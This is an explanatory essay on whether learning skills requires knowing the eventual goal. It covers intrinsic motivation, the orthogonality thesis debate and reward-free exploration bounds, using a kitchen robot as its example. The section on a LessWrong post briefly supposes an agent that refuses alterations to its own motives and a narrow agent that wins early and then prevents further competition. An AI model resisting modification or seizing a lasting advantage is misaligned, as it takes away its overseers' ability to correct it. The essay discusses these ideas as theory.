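# Does learning a skill need a goal to guide it? Curiosity, empowerment and open-ended learning as evidence

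## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies learning by trial and error. A system acts, receives a number that scores the outcome, and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. Usually somebody has fixed the task beforehand, and the number measures success at it. Animals and children also learn a good deal by poking at things, climbing on them and taking them apart, long before they have a use for what they learn. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to build something comparable into machines. Their attempts bear on the general question of whether a learner with limited time must know its eventual goal, the one it will later pursue or be tested on, to choose well what to explore and practise.

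Suppose a family buys a household robot and leaves it alone in the kitchen for a month, without telling it what job it will have when they return. The job may be cooking, cleaning or repairing the appliances. The robot can open drawers, run the tap, crack eggs and unscrew the back of the toaster, but it cannot get good at everything in a month. If it had been told that it would cook, it could practise with knives and heat and leave the toaster alone. Without that information, it needs some other way to choose what to practise.

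Engineers have already built modest versions of this robot. In *ALAN*, Mendonca, Bahl and Pathak (2023) let a real robot arm explore two play kitchens without a task. After fewer than 150 short runs, the arm could reproduce scenes from photographs people showed it, such as an open fridge or a lifted knife. The practical motive is to avoid having to specify every task. *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (2021) points out that writing a separate reward for every kitchen chore takes expertise and time, and that people make mistakes doing it.

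A more recent system uses language models to write the robot's control programs. In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026) had it invent play tasks, attempt them and save the programs that worked. On test tasks withheld from play, it succeeded 43.8% of the time on one simulated benchmark, against 23.2% for a simpler agent that had not played. Some of that gap may come from the system's extra planning and checking. A cleaner measure of the value of play comes from a different simulator, where giving the saved skills to the simpler agent raised its success rate by 8.9 percentage points.

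### The kitchen as a learning problem

The kitchen's state at any moment includes where the pans are, whether the hob is on and how the robot's arm is bent. When the robot takes an action, such as closing its gripper, the kitchen moves to a new state. Which state follows depends partly on chance, since an egg might slip. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A reward is a number for how good an outcome was, and a reward function assigns one to every state. The robot's problem is to find the policy that maximises expected total reward, so the reward function has to capture whatever the family means by "cooking".

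A skill is a policy that reliably brings about a particular kind of outcome, such as getting the fridge open from any arm position. A world model is a learned predictor of what follows from each action. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, trace the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism might carry a small-scale model of reality in its head and try out alternatives there before acting. A robot with a good world model can test a plan for making an omelette before carrying it out. It can also test plans for a reward function that nobody had thought of while it was learning the model, so a world model is an obvious thing for it to learn during a month without a task.

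Exploration means trying an action to find out what happens, even when another action is expected to bring more immediate reward. The crudest method is to take the action that currently looks best most of the time and a random one now and then. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2023) say in their survey, *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, that this works when nearly every action earns some reward and fails when rewards are rare. Their standard example is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player earns nothing until a long and exact sequence of moves leads to an object or an exit. Similarly, a robot rewarded only for a finished omelette has to crack, whisk and heat the eggs in the right order by luck before it has anything to learn from. A reward function can therefore define the goal perfectly and still give the robot no guidance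 about what to try next.

### Four meanings of "guidance"

The claim that learning needs guidance can mean at least four things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

On the strictest reading, goal-directed guidance means choosing what to explore or practise by its expected use for the eventual goal. Such guidance can still lead to broad practice. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, argues that an agent whose only aim is to make paperclips would study electromagnetism as effectively as a curious agent would, so long as it understood that the knowledge would yield more paperclips later. But a learner may not know what will be useful later. A robot in its first week in the kitchen, for example, may know that it is going to be a cook but not that learning to unjam a drawer will matter.

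A robot can also practise under a goal that stands in for the eventual one. In the kitchen test that Keller and colleagues use, the source task is moving a kettle, and the later tasks involve a light switch and a sliding cabinet. Suppose a household robot earned reward all month for moving the kettle and then had to clean. If it cleaned well, that would show that it could practise without the eventual goal, but not that it could have managed with no goal at all.

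A learner can also have general preferences, which favour some experiences over others without specifying a task. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, remarks that nature defines no reward function for organisms, so evolution must have given them preferences. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same reasoning to play and exploration. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to food or comfort, so the inclination is probably inborn. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, imitated evolution on a computer. They placed simple agents in small grid worlds with food hidden in boxes and searched 54,000 reward functions for the one under which the agents ate most over a lifetime. The functions could reward the state of the boxes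 as well as being fed, so the search could select one that rewarded manipulating boxes if it led the agents to eat more. They conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic reward lie on a continuum, depending on how directly the rewarded behaviour serves reproduction.

In a machine, the designer supplies the preferences that evolution gives an animal. Mendonca and colleagues set their robot arm no task, but they rewarded it for visible changes in the scene, did not reward the arm's own movements, and used an object detector to start it near things worth touching. Those preferences suit a robot that will later cook or clean, but they would help less if its job turned out to be listening for gas leaks. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) argues that, across the field, systems without a fixed later task still depend on "an engineered signal or generator" that defines what counts as progress.

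Finally, a learner might have no preference and act at random. If making an omelette takes ten correct steps in a row, and the robot has a one in ten chance of getting each one right, it will succeed about once in ten billion attempts. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, cite the general result that a random walk can take exponentially long to reach distant parts of its environment. Random action is useful as a baseline in experiments, but it isn't a practical way for the robot to spend the month.

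An intrinsically motivated learner pursues an intrinsic reward, which it computes from its own experience, such as surprise or novelty, and not from success at a task. A robot that runs on intrinsic reward alone can be a case of goal-agnostic learning, in which the eventual goal has no influence on what the robot explores or practises. The robot still maximises a reward that somebody chose, and it may pursue stand-in goals along the way. The system of Zhang and colleagues, for example, sets itself play tasks using a built-in preference for rarely tried combinations of object and skill, and for skills that succeed about half the time. Success by such a robot is therefore evidence against the need for the eventual goal, but it is little evidence about whether a learner could do without preferences, since the robot had them from the start.

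### Drives that mention no task

Four drives recur in this research. Curiosity rewards the robot for prediction error, uncertainty or improvement in its predictions, so it can earn reward by visiting an appliance it cannot yet predict. Novelty rewards the robot for reaching situations it has seldom visited, whether or not it could have predicted them. Empowerment measures, in bits, how much the robot's actions can influence what it later observes. Learning progress is how fast the robot's performance or prediction on an activity is improving, and it falls to zero for activities that the robot has mastered or that are too hard for it.

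The categories overlap. Learning progress counts as a form of curiosity when what improves is the agent's predictions, and Barto and colleagues stress that such an agent is rewarded for reducing its errors rather than for being accurate. Empowerment is the least familiar of the four. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) defines it as the most information that an agent could pass, through its actions, into its own later sensations. It is zero where the agent has no control over what it senses. In Belikov's example, an agent in an open square from which four moves lead to four different squares has two bits of empowerment, enough to single out one of four outcomes. A robot stuck where every move leaves it in the same place has none.

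These drives can make the same robot behave in opposite ways. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, tested several of them in a small grid world with walls, slippery ice and fatal lava. An agent rewarded for information gain, a version of curiosity, discovered more of the world in 10,000 steps than any other, but often slid off the ice into the lava. An agent rewarded for empowerment never died but stayed where it started, perhaps partly because it looked only one step ahead. An agent rewarded for the sum of the two saw most of the world and avoided the ice once it had recognised it. A designer who gives the kitchen robot an intrinsic drive therefore has to choose which one, since curiosity could lead it to experiment with the gas hob and empowerment could keep it standing in the middle of the floor.

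### Abilities, goals and the price of keeping them apart

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom (2012) argues for it in *The Superintelligent Will*, using "intelligence" narrowly to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. On this view, a brilliant machine could have no goal except to count the grains of sand on a beach. He allows small exceptions, since a very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. The weak form is the claim that for any achievable goal, some possible intelligent agent pursues it. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be convoluted or inefficient, and will face no difficulties beyond those of the goal itself. Both forms concern which agents could exist and leave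 open how an agent acquires its abilities.

The robot's month bears on the thesis because, if a learner can gather skills only under the direction of its eventual goal, that goal will shape its abilities. The robot that trained as a cook will know a lot about heat and almost nothing about screws, and a family that changes its mind about the robot's job will have to retrain it. The thesis could survive this, because each goal might still have its own capable agent, trained on that goal from the beginning. But intelligence would not be a general tool that can take on any purpose after the fact. If skills can come first, one general learner can serve many goals, and whoever controls it can choose the goal last. The essay *orthogonality is expensive* makes nearly the same distinction, between the freedom to build an agent for any goal and the ability of one finished agent to switch between goals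 while it runs.

Whether an agent can learn something is a separate question from how much time and computation it needs. Broad competence might be possible without guidance from the eventual goal but take far longer to acquire, and much of the evidence shows this pattern. Bostrom notes in passing that a combination of intelligence and goal can be logically possible without being practically easy. *orthogonality is expensive* makes this caveat its main argument. A fully flexible agent keeps its world model, planner and reward function separate, so that anyone can swap in a new reward. It therefore has to learn and store facts that are of no use for its present goal, and plan afresh where a specialist would act from habit. The specialist needs less computation, but its policy may be very bad under any other reward. The essay's argument is based on how the algorithms work and includes no measurements,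 so it doesn't establish how much extra learning, memory and planning flexibility requires.

The usual measure of learning efficiency is sample complexity, the number of trials a learner needs to reach a stated standard of performance. Jin and colleagues proved that, in small, idealised environments, a learner can explore with no information about the eventual reward and then use the data it has collected to work out a nearly optimal policy for any reward function. They also proved that in the hardest environments this exploration takes more trials than learning with a known reward, by a factor equal to the number of states. In a kitchen with a thousand distinguishable states, a robot that does not know its job could need about a thousand times as many trials as one that does. It could then use the same data for cooking, cleaning, repair and any other job the family might name, without further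 trials.

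## Arguments that a learner must have priorities, and the replies

If not knowing its job can cost the kitchen robot a thousand times as many trials, the family might conclude that it should never have left the robot without one. There is also an informal argument for that conclusion, which needs no theorem:

1. There is more to learn than the learner has time for.
2. So the learner must choose what to explore and practise.
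3. To choose, it needs a ranking of the options.
4. Only its eventual goal can supply that ranking.

These premises would imply that a learner without its eventual goal cannot choose what to learn. The first three hold up fairly well. The fourth is false as stated, and most of the disagreement is about a weaker version of it.

### Testing the premises

Machines can save learning time in ways that animals cannot, but the first premise still holds. Gwern's *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* compares a kitten with a robot cat. Every kitten has to learn to pounce from scratch because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into it, whereas engineers can copy a trained network into each new robot and pool the experience of a whole fleet. Suppose that a thousand kitchen robots share their data, that each has ten possible actions at any moment, and that each tries a new ten-step sequence every second.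 In a month they would try about a quarter of the ten billion possible sequences. If the useful sequences had twelve steps, they would try only about a quarter of one per cent.

The second premise is true if it means only that the learner will practise some things and neglect others. But the learner may not be the one who chooses, since a teacher can set the exercises, or the learner can study a record of what other people did. Gwern points to the vast amount of video of people doing things, including foolish stunts, and suggests that humans may already have explored so much that a machine with access to the video needs to explore little for itself.

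A learner can avoid the third premise by acting at random, which involves no ranking. The weakness of this plan is that random actions are very unlikely to produce an omelette. However, Gwern notes that simple random exploration works surprisingly well for neural networks that learn by trial and error, since they can gather far more experience than any animal.

A count of past touches is enough to refute the fourth premise. Suppose the robot has touched the tap 200 times, the fridge door 40 times and the toaster three times. A novelty reward ranks the toaster first, using a count that has nothing to do with cooking or cleaning. Learning progress would probably produce a different ranking, and empowerment another. A defender of the premise will answer that the robot needs a *good* ranking, and that a count of touches is a poor guide to what is worth touching. But if a good ranking means one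 that serves the eventual goal, then knowing the goal helps almost by definition. The premise then shows only that a learner without its goal may choose worse, not how much worse.

### What one observation is worth

Decision theory gives an exact account of what a goal contributes to the ranking. The value of information is the reward a learner can expect if it makes an observation and then acts as well as it can, less the reward it can expect if it acts without looking:

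value of information = E[ max over actions of E(reward | action, observation) ] − max over actions of E(reward | action)

The outer average in the first term runs over the things the learner might observe.

Suppose the kitchen has two identical unlabelled jars, one of sugar and one of salt, and the robot has to bake a cake. A cake made with sugar earns 100 points and one made with salt earns none. If the robot picks a jar blindly, it can expect 50 points. If it tastes one jar first, it can always pick the right one and earn 100. Tasting is therefore worth 50 points, and the robot should do it even if the delay loses it a point. Now suppose the robot has to dust the shelf instead, and earns 100 points for lifting the jars and wiping underneath, whichever jar holds the sugar. Tasting would not change what the robot does, so it is worth nothing, and the delay would still lose the robot a point.

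A robot that doesn't know its job can still use the calculation if it has a rough idea of the jobs it might get. If there is a one in ten chance that it will have to bake, tasting the jar is worth five points on average, and tasting is worthwhile at any chance above one in fifty. These figures don't include the effort of remembering the answer until the job arrives. The robot's eventual goal doesn't guide it, since it would taste the jar even if the family later told it to dust. But it does depend on somebody's list of possible jobs, and a bad list would lead it to taste the wrong things. The fourth premise leaves out this intermediate position.

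### The price of keeping every goal open

The jars also illustrate the burden that Beren Millidge describes in *orthogonality is expensive*. A baker has to know where the sugar is and a duster doesn't, but a robot that must be ready for either job has to learn and remember where it is, along with every other fact that some job might require. Millidge's argument applies only to this readiness to switch goals, which he calls orthogonality at runtime. He distinguishes it from the freedom to build an agent for any goal, which he calls orthogonality in design.

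Millidge explains that agents lose this flexibility to different degrees. An agent that plans every step with a separate world model and reward function stays fully flexible. That takes a lot of computation, so engineers usually have the agent learn a policy or an estimate of how valuable each situation is, and both are tied to the reward used in training. The least flexible agents learn everything from a single reward, as in the original deep Q-learning, an early method for learning video games from the screen image. They learn only what bears on that reward and have no way to recover the rest. A family could not turn such a cook into a cleaner by changing its reward function, and would have to retrain it.

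Millidge concludes that full generality is "prohibitively expensive" and connects this with the no-free-lunch theorem, which concerns the performance of learning or search methods averaged over all possible problems. That average includes problems with nothing in common, but household jobs have a lot in common. For example, a cook and a cleaner open the fridge door the same way. How hard it is to stay ready for many goals must depend on how much those goals share. Millidge himself describes a trade-off curve, with people and large neural networks somewhere between the extremes, and treats its slope as the important unknown. One reader suggested that models trained broadly on human data can pursue any goal a human would plausibly have. If so, a learner can cover a wide range of goals without being ready for every conceivable one.

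Other readers objected to the title of *orthogonality is expensive*. One pointed out on the Effective Altruism Forum that the orthogonality thesis is only about which agents could exist, and doesn't require agents with different goals to resemble one another. Millidge accepted a similar criticism and wondered whether "well factoredness" would be a better name for his subject. The objection doesn't refute his main point, since the thesis can be true even if goals shape what agents know. A critic in another discussion of the essay agreed that, with the same computing power, two agents with different goals would almost certainly learn different things, one more about metallurgy and the other more about prime numbers.

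### Studying electromagnetism for the sake of paperclips

Some people draw the opposite lesson from the thesis's best-known example, an agent that wants only paperclips. They expect it to be a poor scientist because it would have no curiosity about anything else. Yudkowsky replies that these critics are claiming to know a better way to make paperclips than the agent does. If the agent can estimate the results of a plan at least as well as they can, it would also see that research leads to more paperclips, and would do scientific research "for now". For example, electromagnetism is worth studying because it could change how the agent builds its factories. He compares the agent to people whom aliens have offered a million dollars per paperclip. They would have no special difficulty working out what to do, and they wouldn't forget to eat.

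Nate Soares makes a related case in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. He thinks people conflate the enjoyment of curiosity for its own sake, the drive that evolution gave us, and the behaviour that helps us find things out. A capable agent needs the behaviour, and it probably has to notice when something surprises it and investigate until it has an explanation. But it could do this because explanations are useful, just as it could avoid a truck without fearing death, since a wrecked machine can't fetch the coffee.

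An obvious difficulty is that people often investigate things with no use in mind and sometimes find something valuable. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of an odd-looking patch of dirt with treasure underneath. A curious person might dig there, and a calculating machine apparently would not. The supplement answers that our sense of which oddities are worth investigating comes from many past cases in which investigating proved useful. A machine could examine such cases, form the general idea of information that turns out to be valuable for non-obvious reasons, and adopt a policy. It might investigate every strange squawk from the bathroom but check discoloured soil only when that takes little effort. The supplement also suggests that an agent with a built-in curiosity drive might replace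 it with such a calculation, which wouldn't waste time on useless puzzles.

These arguments defend goal-directed guidance. They make a good case that one narrow goal can be enough to motivate very broad study, if the agent understands enough to see how the study serves the goal. They don't show that learning can do without a goal, because the paperclip agent has one from the start and ranks everything by it. They also don't support the fourth premise, which requires that nothing except a goal could produce a ranking.

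*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, grants that an agent can do science without valuing it for its own sake, and that a brilliant paperclip-maker could exist, which it calls logical orthogonality. It disputes "empirical orthogonality", the idea that realistic training, self-modification and competition could plausibly produce such an agent. The post argues that rivals that value intelligence and open options directly have the advantage in the long run, because the paperclip-maker must also preserve a workable concept of a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes, and refuse alterations to itself that would make its motives more adaptable. If that is right, general drives of the kind that empowerment represents would tend to displace narrower goals, as well as guiding learners until they know their goal.

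Several commenters thought that this missed the thesis, which is about the agents somebody could design, though they agreed that competition favours some goals over others. Another doubted that competition favours intelligence in particular. This commenter pointed out that ants have done extremely well by fitting their surroundings closely, and suggested that simple agents might beat clever ones if they copied themselves fast enough. The author replied that ants are not competing with us for control of the future, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. Another objection was that thinking uses energy, so selection should remove any intelligence whose benefits don't make up for the energy it uses. Others answered that intelligence has also been good for obtaining energy.

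The post concedes that its hardest case is a narrow agent that wins early and then prevents further competition. It argues that keeping such a position would take a great deal of intelligence, but this doesn't establish that the agent would have to change its goal. The whole argument rests on reasoning about evolution and human history, and the post doesn't measure how much of a burden a narrow goal is. It names results that would count against it, such as agents with rigid, narrow targets regularly beating agents that optimise for intelligence in complex environments. Even if the agents optimising for intelligence clearly won, that would be evidence about populations of agents over a long period and wouldn't help a family decide what its robot should do this month.

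### The starting problem

The robot that put a value of 50 points on tasting the jar already knew that the jars held different substances, that the cake depended on which one it used, and that a taste would tell them apart. In its first hour in the kitchen it would know none of this. If it assumed that all white powders were the same, it would calculate that tasting was worth nothing, just as it would if its task were to dust the shelf. It wouldn't taste the jar, and it wouldn't discover its mistake until it had spoiled some cakes. Its goal might be definite throughout, but it would lack a world model good enough to show how tasting the jar would help achieve that goal.

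A commenter on Soares's post raised the same difficulty, granting that a superintelligent agent could plan its way into curious behaviour but asking, "how do you get there?" The paperclip agent can choose to study electromagnetism because it can foresee a use for it. The method for dealing with odd patches of dirt requires generalising from a record of past surprises, which a beginner doesn't have.

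A designer could start the robot off with doubts instead of false beliefs. If it assumed a one in twenty chance that the powders differ in a way that matters to cakes, tasting would be worth two and a half points, and the robot would do it. But somebody would have to supply that estimate, which depends on knowledge of kitchens. The robot would also need sensible odds for everything else in the room, and working through all the combinations is not feasible in a realistic kitchen.

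Beginners may be unable to represent the goal. *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* argues that the goals an agent can hold internally depend on the concepts in its world model. A worm with 302 neurons seems to want to avoid extreme heat and cold, but it can't want a job, because it has no concept of one. Similarly, a designer can reward a new robot whenever a meal appears, but if the robot has no concept of a meal, it can't use the goal "make a meal" to decide whether to open the fridge or the toaster first.

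Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has suggested that an agent needs a curiosity drive early in training and could probably do without it later. This is part of his wider account of the brain. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes that account as two interacting systems, one that learns during an animal's life and a mostly hardwired one that provides the goals and reward signals that direct the learning. In forum discussions of curiosity in AI, Byrnes argues that a system which starts out knowing nothing needs this sort of direction. Once it knows a good deal about the world and itself, it can seek out surprises because it has learned that they help with a task such as inventing a better solar cell. He compares this later stage to chess, where a program needs no built-in desire to protect its queen because it can learn from its games that losing her is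 usually bad.

A program that plays chess against itself can learn from the first day, because every game ends with a result, however badly it plays. The early stage is harder for a robot rewarded only for omelettes, which may go the whole month without a result. Byrnes's view is a conjecture about future systems. The main evidence for it is the success of curiosity rewards in games like *Montezuma's Revenge* and the presence of curiosity in quite simple animals. He also doubts that curiosity is enough by itself, because a purely curious system might spend forever finding patterns in the shapes of clouds. If he is right about the order of events, the fourth premise is false at the stage when a learner most needs a ranking, and becomes closer to true as the learner's world model improves.

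Gwern is more sceptical that designers need to build in a drive. He argues that a network given enough training on reward will learn to explore wherever exploring leads to more reward. The world must be unpredictable enough to be worth investigating, but not so unpredictable that nothing learned is useful. The learner must also be able to remember what it finds, act on it, and live long enough for the benefits to make up for the time spent exploring. A robot whose owners erased its memory every hour would gain little from looking in the cupboards. This moves the starting problem from the individual robot to the training process, where the network must still come across reward often enough to learn from it.

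The robot could also start with a world model learned from other people's experience. A reader asked Byrnes whether an agent built on a trained language model could have some goals from the outset and skip the curiosity reward. Such a robot might know that salt looks like sugar before it entered a kitchen, and could sensibly judge the value of tasting the jar's contents in its first minute there. It would have the understanding that Yudkowsky's argument assumes. But the language model would have acquired it by predicting text that people wrote for their own purposes, before anyone gave the robot a job.

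## What mathematics says about the cost of exploring without a goal

The thousandfold increase in exploration quoted earlier for the kitchen robot applies to the hardest idealised worlds, and to a learner that must be ready for any possible goal. If someone has already fixed the goal but hasn't told the learner, the extra exploration needed can be close to zero.

The setting comes from Jin and colleagues and has two phases. The kitchen has S possible states, and the robot has A possible actions in each. A trial lasts H steps, and then the kitchen is reset. In the exploration phase, the robot runs trials and records which states followed which actions, but it receives no reward. In the planning phase, it is given a reward function with values between 0 and 1 at each step, so the total reward for a trial is at most H. It can't run more trials, so it must use its records to produce a policy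 whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. The sample complexity is the number of exploration trials needed to make success very likely. The reward function can be anything, and whoever chooses it may first study the robot's records and pick the task for which it is least prepared.

### Exploring first and planning later

Some states are almost impossible to reach. If an egg comes to rest on its end only once in a million attempts, whatever the robot does, the robot can't learn much about what happens next. Jin and colleagues therefore call a state significant at a given step only if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least ε/(2SH²). There are SH combinations of state and step, and a mistake in any of them can lose at most H points. Ignoring all the insignificant ones therefore lowers the expected score by at most SH × ε/(2SH²) × H = ε/2, which is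 within the allowed error of ε.

The algorithm then works as follows:

1. For each state and each step, the robot gives itself a temporary reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 for everything else. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm finds policies that get there as often as possible.
2. The robot alters these policies so that on arrival it picks an action at random. This ensures that it tries every action there.
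3. It pools all the policies and runs a large number of new trials, each with a policy drawn at random from the pool.
4. It counts the results. If it turned the tap 200 times with a pan underneath, and the pan filled 190 times, it estimates the probability at 0.95.
5. When the reward function arrives, it computes a nearly optimal policy for the world described by its estimates. One standard method, value iteration, starts at the last step and works backwards.

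The pool draws on many specialized policies. For every significant state and every action, it provides data at least 1/(2SAH) times as often as a policy devoted to that state and action would.

The robot does pursue rewards while it explores, but it sets them itself, and they would be the same whatever job came later. A newer algorithm, from *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026), needs only one kind of self-set reward. The learner receives 1/(c + N), where N is how often it has already taken that action in that state at that step, and c is a constant. This rewards novelty, much like the count of touches that ranked the toaster above the tap. Ridel and Cohen prove that a reward of this kind can be enough to prepare a learner for any task in such a world.

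### Why one good model serves every reward

A policy's expected total reward is a sum over states, actions and steps:

expected reward = Σ P(the policy is in state s and takes action a at step h) × reward(s, a, h)

The goal appears only in the reward. The probabilities depend on the policy and on how the kitchen works. If the robot's estimates predict these probabilities well, it can work out the value of any policy under any reward function by multiplying and adding.

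Jin and colleagues proved that, after enough trials, the robot's estimate is wrong by at most ε for every policy and every reward function at once. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the best omelette policy earns 8 points in the real kitchen. Under the robot's model, that policy earns at least 7.9. If the planning method is also accurate to within 0.1, it will return a policy that earns at least 7.8 under the model and therefore at least 7.7 in the real kitchen.

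This works even if the model isn't accurate everywhere. The model can be badly wrong about what happens after an egg lands on its end, because no policy reaches that state often enough for the mistake to matter.

### Where the extra factor comes from

Ridel and Cohen compare the best results for worlds in which the effect of an action can change from step to step. Ignoring constants and logarithms, preparing for every reward function takes on the order of H³S²A/ε² trials, while learning a single task whose reward is available from the start takes on the order of H³SA/ε². An earlier algorithm had already achieved the first rate, and Ridel and Cohen proved that no algorithm can improve on it in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors. The first rate is S times the second, which is where the thousandfold increase in trials came from.

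Suppose a robot plays a gambling machine with four levers. Each lever drops a ball into one of 100 slots, with probabilities that differ slightly between levers. If the robot knows which slots pay, it only has to estimate each lever's average payout, which takes about 1/ε² pulls per lever to get within ε. If it doesn't know, it has to learn the 100 probabilities well enough to get the total right for whichever set of slots turns out to pay, which takes about 100/ε² pulls per lever.

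Jin and colleagues built their worst case from machines of this kind. All the slots are almost equally likely, so small samples reveal very little about them. A branching corridor leads to the machines, and the number of machines and the number of slots in each are both proportional to S. The reward, which is set later, can be placed on any combination of slots in any one machine, so the robot must learn them all in detail. Ridel and Cohen made the example harder by letting the machines change at every step and letting the robot wait before it enters the corridor, so it has to learn each machine separately for each possible arrival time.

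Suppose a toy kitchen has 100 states, four actions and ten steps per trial, and ε is 0.2, or 2% of the maximum total of ten points. With a known reward, the formula gives 10³ × 100 × 4 / 0.04, or 10 million trials. Preparing for every reward takes 1 billion. Training the robot from scratch on each job would therefore take fewer trials if a family had fewer than 100 jobs in mind, and exploring once without a goal would take fewer if it had more. Steier's survey of such results, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), similarly treats the extra factor of S as trials done once at the start and shared among the later tasks.

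The ratio of 100 is more informative than either total, and neither total is a prediction. Ridel and Cohen's proof for their own algorithm multiplies the formula by constants in the hundreds of millions, since such proofs are meant to show how the amount of exploration grows, not to estimate it for a particular kitchen.

The factor of S doesn't depend on long trials or changing rules. Zhang, Du and Ji (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning*, studied worlds whose rules stay the same throughout a trial, and capped the total reward at 1 however long the trial lasted. Preparing for every reward then takes about S²A/ε² trials, and H matters only through a logarithm. The best result they cite for a known reward has a leading term of SA/ε², so the ratio is still S.

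### When somebody has already fixed the goal

The worst case allows someone to design a task around the gaps in the robot's records. A family would be more likely to choose a job, or a short list of jobs, without looking at the records. Jin and colleagues left open the question of whether less exploration would be enough if the reward function were fixed in advance and only hidden from the learner.

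Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that if the number of possible reward functions is at most polynomial in S, A and H, the leading term falls to H³SA/ε², the same as for a reward known from the start. They call this case reward-agnostic exploration, and use reward-free exploration for the harder case in which any reward may turn up. The polynomial limit is generous. In the toy kitchen, where SAH is 4,000, it would allow a list of 4,000², or 16 million, jobs. The result requires that the reward functions be chosen without looking at the data.

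Opinion polls rely on the same principle. A random sample of a thousand people gives a fairly accurate answer to almost any question, even one written after the pollsters have chosen whom to phone. But someone who had studied the sample could construct a question on which those thousand people happened to be unrepresentative. Similarly, with the gambling machine, about 1/ε² pulls of a lever are enough to estimate the average payout for one set of paying slots, even if the robot isn't told which set until afterwards. It needs the other 99/ε² or so pulls to protect itself against a set chosen to exploit its errors.

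The length of the list matters only through its logarithm. The natural logarithm of a thousand is about 7, and the logarithm of a million is about 14. Preparing for every possible reward is different, because there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways just to label each of 100 states as good or bad. The logarithm of that number is about 69, and in general the logarithm is proportional to the number of states, S. This is essentially why the factor of S returns when the list has no limit.

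The robot does well without using the contents of the list to decide how to explore. In Ridel and Cohen's formal problem, the learner knows which class the reward will come from, but their algorithm doesn't use the contents of the class. It constructs its exploration policy from S, A, H, the accuracy and the permitted chance of failure. The size of the class affects only how many trials it then runs and how cautiously it plans. Li and colleagues also choose where to explore by a formula that contains no rewards. Two families with completely different lists of the same length would have robots that did the same things all month. By contrast, the robot that tasted the jar because it might have to bake a cake was relying on what was on the list and how likely each job was.

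So the robot can explore without any guidance from its eventual goal and, as far as the leading term is concerned, pay nothing for it. There is a second term, however. The full bound that Ridel and Cohen prove is

H³SA/ε² + H⁴S²A/ε

The second term covers learning how to reach everything before the main round of data collection. Theorists call it lower-order because it grows more slowly as ε shrinks, but it is the larger of the two unless ε is below 1/(HS). In the toy kitchen, this threshold is 0.001, or one part in 10,000 of the highest possible total.

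| Accuracy ε (out of 10 points) | Reward known from the start | Reward hidden, from a limited list | Any reward at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 million | 2 billion | 1 billion |
| 0.01 | 4 billion | 44 billion | 400 billion |
| 0.001 | 400 billion | 800 billion | 40 trillion |

At an accuracy of 0.2, the robot would do better to ignore the list and prepare for everything. The list starts to help at around 1/H, which is 0.1 here, and the amount of exploration needed approaches that for a known reward only when the family demands extreme precision. This is still a large improvement on the algorithm of Li and colleagues. According to Ridel and Cohen, the corresponding term for that algorithm was H⁶S⁴A⁴/ε, and in the toy kitchen it would have dominated until ε fell to about 0.00000000002. Nobody has proved that the remaining extra term is unavoidable. Ridel and Cohen note that at moderate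 accuracy there is still a gap between what their algorithm needs and the best known lower bound, so a hidden goal may require less extra exploration than the middle column suggests.

### Drives that look alike can differ enormously

All these figures are for well-designed exploration. The theory gives little support to the idea that just any drive to see everything would do about as well.

In maximum-entropy exploration, the learner looks for a policy that spreads its visits over the states as evenly as possible. Jin and colleagues examined an existing algorithm for this. A perfectly even policy would cover the world about as well as their own pool of policies, but the algorithm finds only an approximately even one. To make the approximation good enough, they needed a number of trials that grows as S⁵, while their own method needs a number that grows as S². In the toy kitchen, that difference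 alone is a factor of a million.

They also considered an older method called R-max, adapted to give the learner a reward of 1 for any state it hasn't yet visited a set number of times and 0 afterwards. This is also a novelty reward, and it does eventually cover everything, but Ridel and Cohen put the exploration it needs at about H¹¹S²A/ε³. For the toy kitchen at ε = 0.2, that is 500 million times the best rate. How quickly the novelty bonus fades also matters. Zhang, Du and Ji describe how an earlier group removed a factor of H by shrinking the bonus in proportion to 1/N instead of the traditional 1/√N.

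These comparisons are between guarantees, and a method with a poor guarantee may do much better in an ordinary environment such as a kitchen. Still, they suggest that if a particular curious or novelty-seeking agent learns slowly in an experiment, that is weak evidence about exploration without a goal in general.

### Worlds with too many states to list

A factor of S is tolerable when S is 100. But a kitchen with just 20 things that can each be on or off, or open or shut, has 2²⁰ states, about a million. A learner that treats each state as a separate case has too many to learn, whether or not it knows its goal. It has to generalise, and how much not knowing the goal slows it down then depends on what makes generalising possible.

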